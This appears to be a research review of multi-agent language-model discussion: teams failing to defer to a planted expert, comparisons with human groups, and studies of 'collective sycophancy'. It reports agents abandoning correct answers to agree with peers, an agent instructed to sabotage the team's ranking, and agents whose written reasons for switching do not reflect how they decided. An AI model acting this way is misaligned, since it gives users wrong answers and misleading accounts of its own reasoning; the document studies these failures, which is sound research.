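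## Whether a discussing team follows its best member

In the evacuation task, no agent knew enough to choose correctly alone. Pappu and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which one agent knows much more than the rest and the team only has to follow it. They released their paper in February 2026 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

### Teams with a planted expert

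Each team had four agents, which first answered alone. They then shared their answers and talked for four rounds, speaking in random order and with the whole conversation in view. Finally, each agent answered again, and a majority vote decided the team's answer, with ties broken at random. No agent had a special role or an extra vote, so an expert was outvoted if the other three agreed on a different answer.

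Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranked 15 items for survival, one after a Moon landing and the other after a yacht fire at sea. In the third, a hidden-profile task, the team ranked four candidates for student president. To create an expert, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent specialists' reasoning about every item in the survival tasks, or all the hidden facts about the candidates in the third task. The agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Some teams used only one model and others mixed the two.

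A team can fall short of its expert because it does not know which agent that is, or because it knows and still does not follow. To separate the two, the experimenters ran each task with and without naming the expert. If $E$ is the expert's accuracy alone and $T$ the team's, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$E - T_{\text{unnamed}} = \underbrace{(T_{\text{named}} - T_{\text{unnamed}})}_{\text{identification gap}} + \underbrace{(E - T_{\text{named}})}_{\text{leveraging gap}}.$$

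A lower error is better for rankings, so the signs are reversed. The message that named the expert told the other agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging.

The next table shows the average error, counted in places out of position. The last column gives the average error for a random order.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Random order |
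|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 74.7 |
| Lost at sea | 20–21 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 74.7 |
| Student president | 2.5–2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

When teams were told which member was the expert, their errors were on average 82% larger than the expert's on the Moon task, 59% larger on the sea task and 74% larger on the election task. The expert's ranking appeared in the conversation, so a team could have matched the expert by copying it. Naming the expert made almost no difference in the two survival tasks. It helped in the election task, where teams without that information did worse than a random ranking because the shared facts misled them.

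Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is following the expert, not finding it. Their results give good evidence that teams fail to follow the expert on these tasks, but they do not show that finding it is a smaller problem. If agents ignore the expert even when told who it is, telling them changes nothing, so the identification gap can be small even when a team had no idea who the expert was.

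A control experiment makes it unlikely that discussion worsens answers just by adding noise. When all four agents received the expert information, their teams scored 16.2 on the Moon task, 19.1 on the sea task and 1.8 on the election task, about the same as one expert alone. The control used only nine runs per task, and four agents with the same information have little to argue about, but it shows that the discussion procedure can preserve a good answer.

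The wording of the instruction mattered more than the first results suggest. An automated search for a better prompt reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone scored 13.6, so the new prompt closed two thirds of the gap. It told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly, so these models can defer if the instruction is strict enough. But Pappu and colleagues point out that such a prompt makes the discussion redundant, and a builder who knows which agent is the expert could use its ranking directly.

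In another version of the tasks, each agent had a different part of the expert information, and the message identified who had which part. The teams' errors were 110% larger than those of an agent with all the information on the Moon task, 42% larger on the sea task and 17% larger on the election task. No team member had all the information, so these figures measure how well agents pool facts, not whether they follow their best member. The 17% has a standard error of 18 points, so there may have been no shortfall on the election task.

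### Compromise and deference in the transcripts

The conversations suggest why naming the expert had so little effect. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues call this integrative compromise, settling on a position between the expert's view and the others'. They contrast it with the kind of deference Zagzebski recommends.

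Compromise can make a team better than its average member but still worse than its expert. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, where the expert puts it, and the other three agents put it fifth. The four agents are wrong by an average of six places. If they settle on ninth, the team is wrong by four places, which is better than the other three agents but worse than the expert. The results fit this pattern, since the teams generally matched or beat their average member.

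Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled each turn for these habits in about 30 conversations per task, all with the expert named. Two human annotators checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table gives the correlation between how often each habit occurred and how far the team fell short of its expert, so a positive number means the habit went with worse results.

| Behaviour | Moon survival | Lost at sea | Student president |
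|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On the Moon and election tasks, teams did better when the non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when either the expert or the non-experts compromised. The expert's persistence was clearly linked to better results only on the election task. On the sea task, none of the correlations could be distinguished from zero, and the one for persistence was in the opposite direction.

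These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors. A team whose members disagree more at the start has more to negotiate, so it may both compromise more and produce a worse ranking. The conversations also came from three mixtures of models, and a model that compromises more may simply be worse at the task. The stricter prompt is better evidence because the error fell when the experimenters changed the instruction, although that prompt did much more than forbid compromise.

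### Adding non-experts

As teams grew from two to four to eight agents, they fell further behind their expert. The correlation between team size and the shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59 across the three ranking tasks, and it held whether or not the team knew who the expert was. Pappu and colleagues call this expertise dilution.

Every team had exactly one expert, so as teams grew, the number of non-experts rose from one to three to seven. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding less knowledgeable agents, but provides little evidence about adding agents as good as the existing members.

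Human groups showed the opposite trend on the same Moon task. *Group composition and performance*, Bottger's doctoral thesis on 70 discussing groups, found that performance rose by about the same amount each time group size doubled, and rose more steeply when the members were more able. The two results are compatible, because each new person brings some knowledge and may be the best member, whereas the added agents had no expert information. Bottger also measured the quality of the groups' rankings rather than how far they fell short of the best member.

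### Five benchmarks

Models differ in what they know, so an experiment using ordinary test questions doesn't have to make one of them the expert. Pappu and colleagues put together a different team of four for each of five benchmarks and gave each team 100 problems. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH-500, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields).

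Most of the teams had one member well ahead of the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 12.5% and 15%. The mathematics team was made up of much older models. Its best member, GPT-4o-mini, scored 73.5%, and its two weakest solved just over a third of the problems.

| Benchmark | Plain vote | Team, unaided | Best single model | Team, expert named | At least one right |
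|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

The unaided teams beat the plain vote on all five benchmarks. Choi and colleagues had found that discussion adds little to a vote among copies of one model, but these teams had a stronger member to learn from. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored twice as high with discussion as with a vote and came within a point of GPT-5, its strongest member, although no agent knew that GPT-5 was the strongest. The study didn't have agents reconsider their answers alone, so some of the gain may come from having more chances to think.

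The unaided teams also scored below their best member on all five benchmarks, but on four the difference was two points or less. With 100 problems, a score of 76% has a standard error of about four points. Comparing two methods on the same problems is more precise, but a two-point difference could still mean that the team corrected five of the best model's answers and got seven wrong that the model had right. Only the 10.5-point shortfall on MATH-500 is large enough to take seriously by itself.

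Even that shortfall depends on how the agents talked. The mathematics team scored 70% in the debate format of Du and colleagues, and 71% in a version that let agents stay silent if they had nothing to add. When no expert was named, debate also beat the best single model by two points on GPQA, and the version with silence beat it by two points on Humanity's Last Exam. These differences are as uncertain as the others, but they make it hard to say that discussing teams always fall below their best member.

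The paper's headline range of 6.3% to 41.1% is the unaided team's shortfall from the at-least-one-correct bound, as a fraction of that bound. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, it is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1%. The paper's conclusion attributes this range to teams that knew who the expert was, but the same calculation for those teams gives a range from 3.7% on SimpleQA to 24.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

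Telling the team which agent was the expert raised its score on GPQA by 7 points, leaving it 5.8 below the bound. It added 9 points on SimpleQA, leaving a gap of 2.3, and 12 on MATH-500, leaving a gap of 4. By the paper's own definitions, finding the right agent was a bigger problem than following it on these three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, naming the expert made no difference, so following it was the bigger problem.

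The results may differ from those on the survival tasks partly because these questions offer no middle position. In the survival tasks, an agent can compromise with the expert by moving an item from fifth to ninth place, but an answer halfway between two dates or two chemical compounds would be obviously wrong. The stronger models may also have been better at following an argument or an instruction. The study does not separate these explanations.

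When teams were told which member was the expert, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A deployed system could not repeat this, because the experimenters chose the expert for each problem after marking the answers. They named an agent that had answered correctly if there was one, and otherwise the model with the best overall score. An agent could therefore have reached the bound by always copying the named expert's answer, without understanding the questions.

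The SimpleQA prompt went further and stated that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct", which was false on the 38% of questions that no agent had answered correctly. The team's 60% on SimpleQA therefore mostly measures how far the agents obeyed the prompt. A builder who has only overall test scores could name the same model as the expert every time, and a perfectly obedient team would then score the same as that model alone.

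The results for unaided teams are more useful to a builder who does not know which model is strongest. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the plain vote scored 55.0%, the unaided team 60.8% and the best single model 63.8%. Discussion therefore recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the vote lost by counting everyone equally. But it took at least 24 replies per question (four first answers, 16 discussion turns and four final answers). The best model needs only one reply per question, and a test on a few hundred labelled questions would usually have identified it.

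### What human groups do

Pappu and colleagues write that people, unlike the AI teams in their study, reliably match an expert's performance once they know who the expert is. They ran no human groups themselves, but cite Yetton and Bottger's 1982 test of a best-member strategy, a 1983 paper by the same two researchers, and work on member expertise by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002). Other research on human groups is less favorable.

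Human groups usually do better than their average member. In *The Joint Effects of Group Composition and Instruction in Consensus-Seeking*, Waugh (1996) draws on Gayle Hill's 1982 review of the research to report that they typically do no better than their most capable member. According to Hill, a group can solve difficult problems better than any of its members only if it has people whose knowledge does not overlap and they work that knowledge into the solution.

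Groups of people also fall short of the at-least-one-correct bound. The National Academies' *Enhancing Team Performance* calculates that if each person has probability $p$ of solving a puzzle and one solver is enough, a group of $r$ people should solve it with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. Four people who each succeed 40% of the time should solve it 87% of the time. Groups in free discussion generally fall well below this figure, so a gap like the one Pappu and colleagues found on the benchmarks does not by itself distinguish models from people.

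The closest comparison comes from *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014), in which 79 groups of about four Dutch students did the same Moon task. Another 48 groups, of about three Romanian students each, did a similar task about surviving a plane crash in the Canadian winter. Negative numbers in the table show how much worse the groups did than their best member, in points of ranking error.

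| Task and instruction | Groups | Compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Winter: find the most capable member and improve on that ranking | 12 | −6.2 |
| Winter: agree on every item | 11 | −7.8 |
| Moon: no instruction | 21 | −2.5 |
| Moon: design a rule for beating the best member | 21 | −1.4 |
| Moon: agree on every item | 18 | +1.4 |
| Moon: design a rule after reading how ants follow a successful forager | 19 | +3.1 |

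The average difference between the Moon groups and their best members was 0.01 points, while the AI teams were about ten points worse than their planted expert. The winter groups' results weaken this contrast. They fell short of their best members by 5.5 points on average, and even the groups told to look for their best member did not match that person. Nobody told them who it was, so they may have failed to find the right person or failed to follow.

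A group can also match its best member's score without deferring to that member, by combining what each member knows. The Moon groups could do this because the best student, though about ten points better than the average member, had no notes from NASA, and the others knew useful things too. In the AI teams, the expert already had all the specialists' reasoning, so the others could add little useful knowledge but could still introduce mistakes.

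Bottger provides better evidence that people follow expertise. In discussions of the Moon task, members' actual influence on the ranking depended mainly on how much they knew, while their perceived influence depended mainly on how much they talked. Feedback also helps. In an experiment by Tajeddin, Safayeni and colleagues, whose abstract appeared on Social Science Space (2011), groups that received performance feedback gradually recognised the more expert member, and influence within the group shifted.

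There is also direct evidence that people give weak members too much say. The review *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", the tendency of small groups to treat everyone's opinion as equally good. Members also match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

Experiments with pairs show what this costs. In a study by Bahrami and colleagues, which *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* summarises, two people decided together which of two displays contained an odd target. Each person's sensitivity, $s$, measures how well they can tell the displays apart. The pair did better than its better member only if the weaker one was at least 0.4 times as sensitive. This fits a model in which the two share their confidence and the pair's sensitivity is

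$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_{\min}+s_{\max}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which exceeds $s_{\max}$ only when $s_{\min}/s_{\max}$ is above $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92. If their errors were independent, ideal weighting would give $\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2}$, or 1.04, so the weaker partner does harm only by having too much influence.

According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, pairs of unequal ability did worse than their better member, even when the same person was consistently the weaker one. This loss disappeared when partners reported their confidence through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied, instead of talking freely. Partners of similar ability, however, gained more from talking than from using the system.

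Groups of people do best when a correct answer is easy to check. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three to five people cracked a code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Each guess received feedback, so the others did not have to take a member's good idea on trust.

The claim that people defer where models do not is therefore too strong. Human groups sometimes match or beat their best member, but they also dilute expertise by averaging it with other members' views, even when the difference in ability is large and constant. A fair comparison would put the same expert in human and AI groups, identify the expert to each group in the same words, and give both groups the same task.

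### A deliberately bad member

One advantage of giving everyone a say is that a single bad member can do little damage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking for the Moon or sea task and told it to make the team's result worse. No other agent had special information. The teams' rankings were only slightly worse than without the saboteur, across several team sizes and mixtures of models.

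The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, with only three runs per condition. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise diluted the bad ranking just as it had diluted the expert's. But the agents knew enough to rank the items much better than chance, so they may have recognised a bad argument. The study also did not test a ranking with a single harmful change, which is harder to reject than one that is wrong everywhere.

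The study also did not test a saboteur labeled as the expert. A team that weights four views equally gives such an agent a quarter of the influence, while a team that obeys the label gives it all the influence. The strict prompt that worked well on the Moon task would then make the team easier to sabotage, so a builder who uses one needs to trust the source of the label.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. Testing this would require comparing models before and after that training, which they did not do. People also tend to compromise with someone who knows more, so models may have learned the habit from text that people wrote.

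## Collective sycophancy

In research on language models, sycophancy originally meant a model's tendency to agree with its user rather than answer accurately. The compromises in the Moon discussions suggest that models may treat each other the same way. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task in the discussion. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match the others' wrong one, and a sycophantic judge endorses a polished or confident response without checking it. If enough agents behave like this, the group's consensus is no longer evidence that its answer is right.

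### Reasonable and unreasonable switches

An agent that changes its answer after reading the others' answers may be right to do so, depending on how much evidence those answers provide. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and one answers no while the other four answer yes. The odds on yes are 1.5⁴/1.5, or about 3.4, so the dissenter should switch. But if the other four are copies of one model that always give the same answer, they count as a single agent. The odds are then even, and the dissenter has no reason to switch.

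In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished people who follow a group to be right from people who follow it to be accepted. An experimenter can't observe a model's motives, but can change a detail that has no bearing on the right answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a vote on which fruit to display in a room to test whether models conform under social pressure. The prompt gave the model a private preference, such as apples, and reported that other participants preferred bananas. It also said that the ballot was either secret or visible to everyone. Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was public, even though secrecy has no bearing on which fruit looks better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was not among the four, but it conformed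 much more when the prompt said that votes would affect later evaluations. The question had no right answer, so the experiment shows that models respond to social pressure but not that they would give up a correct answer because of it.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open-weight models on questions with right answers. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the models abandoned their own answer for it 13.3% of the time. This rate rose to 16.4% when the prompt assigned the model and its peers to "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when it put the peers in "Group Green" instead. The colours gave no information about who was reliable, so reasonable updating cannot explain the difference. The effect was much smaller than in the 1990 human experiment that inspired the design, where conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with the participant's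 own group and 8% with the other group.

A reasonable agent would also give more weight to better sources. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found little sign of this in eight models, which followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time whether it came from an executive or from a few people's casual remarks. However, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight models sensibly gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its professional status.

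### Counting switches in both directions

With an answer key, an experimenter can compare how often agents abandon right answers with how often they correct wrong ones. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this with 3,299 reasoning questions. Each model answered once alone and once after six scripted peers had all given the same answer.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers abandoned when peers were wrong |
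|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-7B copied its peers almost regardless of whether they were right. Qwen2-72B showed some judgment, as it was about twice as likely to accept its peers' corrections as to adopt their mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B was the least likely to adopt its peers' mistakes, but it also ignored 88% of their corrections. A low conformity rate is therefore not enough to show that an agent is discussing well.

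In another version, the peers gave right answers in earlier rounds and then a wrong one. The largest models in five series abandoned 31.3% of their right answers, compared with 23.5% without this history. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, so some of this increase may not be sycophancy. When the peers had been wrong earlier and were now right, the models got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but rejecting the peers' correct answer looks more like excessive distrust.

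Asking the agents why they switched is not enough to establish the reason. When Weng and colleagues questioned models that had gone along with the group, Llama 3 70B's answers acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

### Changes that peers did not cause

Models also change their answers when they are simply asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Each agent answered again on 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, under three separate conditions.

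| What the agent saw | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Only its own earlier answer | 37.0% |
| The other agents' answers too | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasons | 50.6% |

Without the first condition, an experimenter would blame the peers for many changes they did not cause. The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

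Hao and colleagues isolated the effect of peers by looking at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of them (29%), the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers without any reasons. The change was from wrong to right in 349 cases, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316. Hao and colleagues call all 960 changes "strict conformity", but adopting an answer without hearing the reasons can be sensible, as in the four-to-one example. The agents also showed some ability to choose well. After adjustment for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents accepted an available correction about 33% of the time and gave up a right answer about 24% of the time.

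In a further 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers but switched after reading their reasons. These switches corrected 146 wrong answers and made 166 correct answers wrong, so the reasons were about as likely to mislead as to help. This comparison somewhat understates how much reasons can help, because about half of the agents that were wrong, and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, had no correct peer to learn from.

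To find out when agents make up their minds, Batra and colleagues forced each agent to answer after it had read its peers' responses but before it wrote any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The gap was 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points for Gemma 4 E4B. The explanation an agent writes for a switch is therefore often not how it reached its decision. The switch is not necessarily sycophantic, though, since the agent had already read its peers' reasons and may have found them convincing.

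### From a minority to a false consensus

Small errors of this kind can compound over several rounds. Suppose five agents, P, Q, R, S and T, discuss a yes-or-no question. P, Q and R start with the right answer but are unsure, while S and T are wrong and very confident. Each agent adds up the stated confidence behind each answer. R switches if the other answer is ahead at all, Q if it leads by more than 100 points, and P if it leads by more than 200. An agent that switches reports 80% confidence in its new answer.

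| | P | Q | R | S | T | Right–wrong | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | right, 70 | right, 60 | right, 50 | wrong, 95 | wrong, 95 | 3–2 | 10 |
| Round 1 | right, 70 | right, 60 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 95 | wrong, 95 | 2–3 | 140 |
| Round 2 | right, 70 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 95 | wrong, 95 | 1–4 | 280 |
| Round 3 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 80 | wrong, 95 | wrong, 95 | 0–5 | 430 |

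A vote at the start would have produced the right answer, but a vote after any of the three rounds produces the wrong one. R switches because S and T are confident, not because it has new evidence. But Q counts R as a third independent supporter of the wrong answer, and P then counts Q as a fourth.

Whether the switches were reasonable depends on how well the agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose P, Q and R report their accuracy correctly and all five agents make independent errors. If S and T are right 95% of the time when they claim 95% confidence, the odds favour their answer by about 100 to 1, and the others should switch. If S and T are right only 60% of the time when they make that claim, the odds favour the original majority by about 1.6 to 1.

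Real debates show parts of this process. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and they abandoned more right answers in the second round of debate than in the first. Yao and colleagues found that agents echoed each other less in the first round than in later ones. The earlier work on influence showed that confident agents tend to lead.

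### What a vote is worth after discussion

A vote after discussion can be weaker evidence than one before it, even when nobody has been misled. In the earlier example of five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, a five-to-none vote before discussion gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the majority is right, while a three-to-two vote gives odds of only 4 to 1.

Now suppose the agents talk first and all adopt the majority's answer. Every vote is then five to none. The discussion doesn't change any of the group's decisions, so the group is still right 94% of the time. But the odds that a unanimous vote is right are now only about 16 to 1, and a user can no longer tell which decisions were close.

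Batra and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026 with groups of three copies of a model. For two of their models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote among independent agents that used the same amount of compute. The gain for the third model was smaller and uncertain. But debate raised the share of questions on which the group was unanimously wrong by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with having the agents reconsider alone. In longer debates, the three agents were equivalent to little more than one independent opinion. A builder who checks only accuracy would miss the additional unanimous errors, which matter a great deal if a system acts automatically whenever its agents agree.

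### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In September 2025, Yao and colleagues tried to measure how much sycophancy harms debates. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in groups of two or three, with and without a judge, on MMLU-Pro and a set of common-sense questions.

The study's main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. Without a judge, a debate counts as collapsed unless every agent ends with the right answer. Debates collapsed on 55% to 86% of these questions with two agents and 27% to 52% with three. With a judge, a debate collapses if the judge picks a wrong answer, which happened 31% to 59% of the time. The figures without a judge overstate the harm, because a debate counts as collapsed even if two of three agents are right and would win a vote.

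To connect collapse with sycophancy, the study used GPT-5-mini to read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echoing). On the common-sense questions, agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the scoring criteria included whether an agent had changed its response to match the others, so part of the correlation comes from how the scores were defined.

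According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy lowers accuracy below that of a single agent, but the results are more mixed. Debates without a judge beat the better of their models working alone in 7 of 14 comparisons, and debates with a judge did so in all 14, though often by less than a point. The comparisons did not include a vote on the agents' first answers, so they do not show what the discussion itself contributed.

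A second experiment set the agents' sycophancy with eight system prompts. The "troublemaker" at level 1 was told to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, and the "peacemaker" at level 8 was told to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy. On the common-sense questions, two Qwen agents scored 83.6% without these prompts and between 82.0% and 83.9% across 45 combinations of levels. A Qwen and a Llama agent scored 81.0% without the prompts and between 79.0% and 82.1% across 81 combinations. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations in any debate was 5.9 points, on MMLU-Pro.

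Pairs of peacemakers usually did badly, which is good evidence that extreme agreeableness is harmful. The paper's main recommendation is to mix peacemakers with troublemakers, but the evidence for that is weaker. The best Qwen–Llama pair on the common-sense questions was two troublemakers, and picking the best of 81 combinations in hindsight could produce a one-point gain by luck.

Changing the judge's level of sycophancy hardly affected accuracy. The judge had to choose one debater's answer, so even a judge told to please everyone had to take a side when the debaters disagreed.

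### Debate against reconsidering alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-correction, which their later study of 13 models did not do. In May 2026, they had teams of ten copies of a small model answer and then revise twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine responses. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own. In a third condition, it read responses to unrelated problems, to test whether extra text is itself distracting. A plurality vote decided the answer each time.

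| Questions and model | One agent, first answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
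| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six cases, though for Llama the difference could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled after a debate, but it rose slightly more when the agents never saw each other's work. This suggests that the large gains from discussion in the later study also came mostly from agents reconsidering their own answers.

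The paper attributes the failures of debate to three causes: conformity, fragility when the prompt contains more text, and a final vote that discards correct answers. Ministral on GSM-Hard is the clearest case of fragility. Unrelated text lowered its score by 17 points compared with self-correction, and relevant responses lowered it by another 11. The Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers during debate, but they agreed with each other less than after self-correction, so they were not simply following the majority.

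The evidence for conformity is less clear than the paper's headline figure suggests. The paper reports that up to 85.5% of agents adopted their peers' most common answer, but its appendices show that this figure includes agents that already held it. In a test of Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning, the "sycophancy" rate was 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answer. Comparing agreement across conditions gives better evidence. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen2.5-7B agents giving the most common answer rose from 58% to 84% during debate, but only to 73% during self-correction.

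The third cause, a failure of the vote, may not be needed to explain the results. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents in a debate corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as a constructive exchange that the vote then wasted. But with about 60% of agents right, average accuracy rises only if the correction rate is more than 1.5 times the abandonment rate, and here it was 1.47 times.

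The results may not apply to stronger models. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step, debate raised the team's score on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction. That is a difference of three questions out of 100, but the models that did not reason at length showed the opposite pattern.

### Keeping the first vote

The simplest remedy is to collect the agents' answers privately first and use that vote as the group's decision. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared votes before and after two rounds of debate in ten teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After debate, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both common-sense questions, where all ten teams did worse, and MMLU, where one team fell from 40% to 28%. On school arithmetic, it rose by 0.3 points. The agents never reconsidered alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the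 loss came from their peers. Whatever the cause, keeping the first vote would have been more accurate on average for two of the three question sets.

Stopping at the first vote can also give up some accuracy. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after a full exchange of reasons. Having the agents reconsider alone also raised it to 77.4%, and the full exchange used 57% more tokens. The mixed teams that Pappu and colleagues studied gained more from discussion because one member was much stronger than the others. A builder who lets agents talk can still store their first answers at no extra cost and use the original split as a measure of doubt.

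An agent's first answer has to come from a separate request that doesn't include its peers' responses. The debate prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells agents to work through the key steps again before reading their peers' responses, but the same prompt already contains those responses. A language model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, and Batra and colleagues found that many changes of answer are already determined by then.

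### Other remedies

Hiding identities removes some of the social pressure. Secret ballots reduced conformity in four of the six models that Bito and colleagues tested, but the task was choosing a fruit, which has no correct answer, so the test could not measure accuracy. Removing group labels also prevents the irrational effects that Soffer and colleagues found. But anonymity also prevents an agent from giving more weight to responses from peers with a good record.

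Letting each agent read fewer responses reduces token use but barely improves accuracy. When Bertalanič and Fortuna reduced the number of peers from nine to two, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy changed from 58.8% to 59.7% on GSM-Hard and stayed at 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. Token use fell by more than half, but self-correction still used fewer tokens and was more accurate.

Assigning one agent to dissent may not reduce conformity, because models do not reliably respond to a dissenter the way people do. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They conformed about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. In models, Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and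 the ally from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Weng and colleagues found that a single dissenter greatly reduced Llama 3 70B's conformity but raised Qwen2-72B's from about 30% to 40%.

The dissenters in these experiments also gave the right answer. An agent assigned to oppose the majority will argue for a wrong answer whenever the majority is right, which is most of the time in a competent group. When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents challenge the group's final answer, the replacement answers were no better overall.

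Telling agents to care about accuracy has had uneven results. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, but they abandoned right answers at least as often as before. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers after peers they had learned to trust gave a wrong one. This cut the share of right answers that Llama 3 70B abandoned from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. Reasoning before answering worked more consistently. Across the 12 models that Soffer and colleagues tested, it cut conformity to a wrong majority without group labels from 13.3% to 6.7%.

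### The risk of stubborn agents

In most of these experiments, the peers are wrong by design, so agents do better by resisting them. In real use, the peers are often right, and an agent that ignores them loses the benefit of the discussion. Qu and colleagues (2026), whom Soffer and colleagues cite, found that reasoning step by step also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. Weng and colleagues gave models a more independent persona, which made them less likely to follow wrong peers but also less likely to accept corrections. Hao and colleagues tried to stop agents from changing their answers, without knowing which answers were right. Their method reduced both helpful and harmful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

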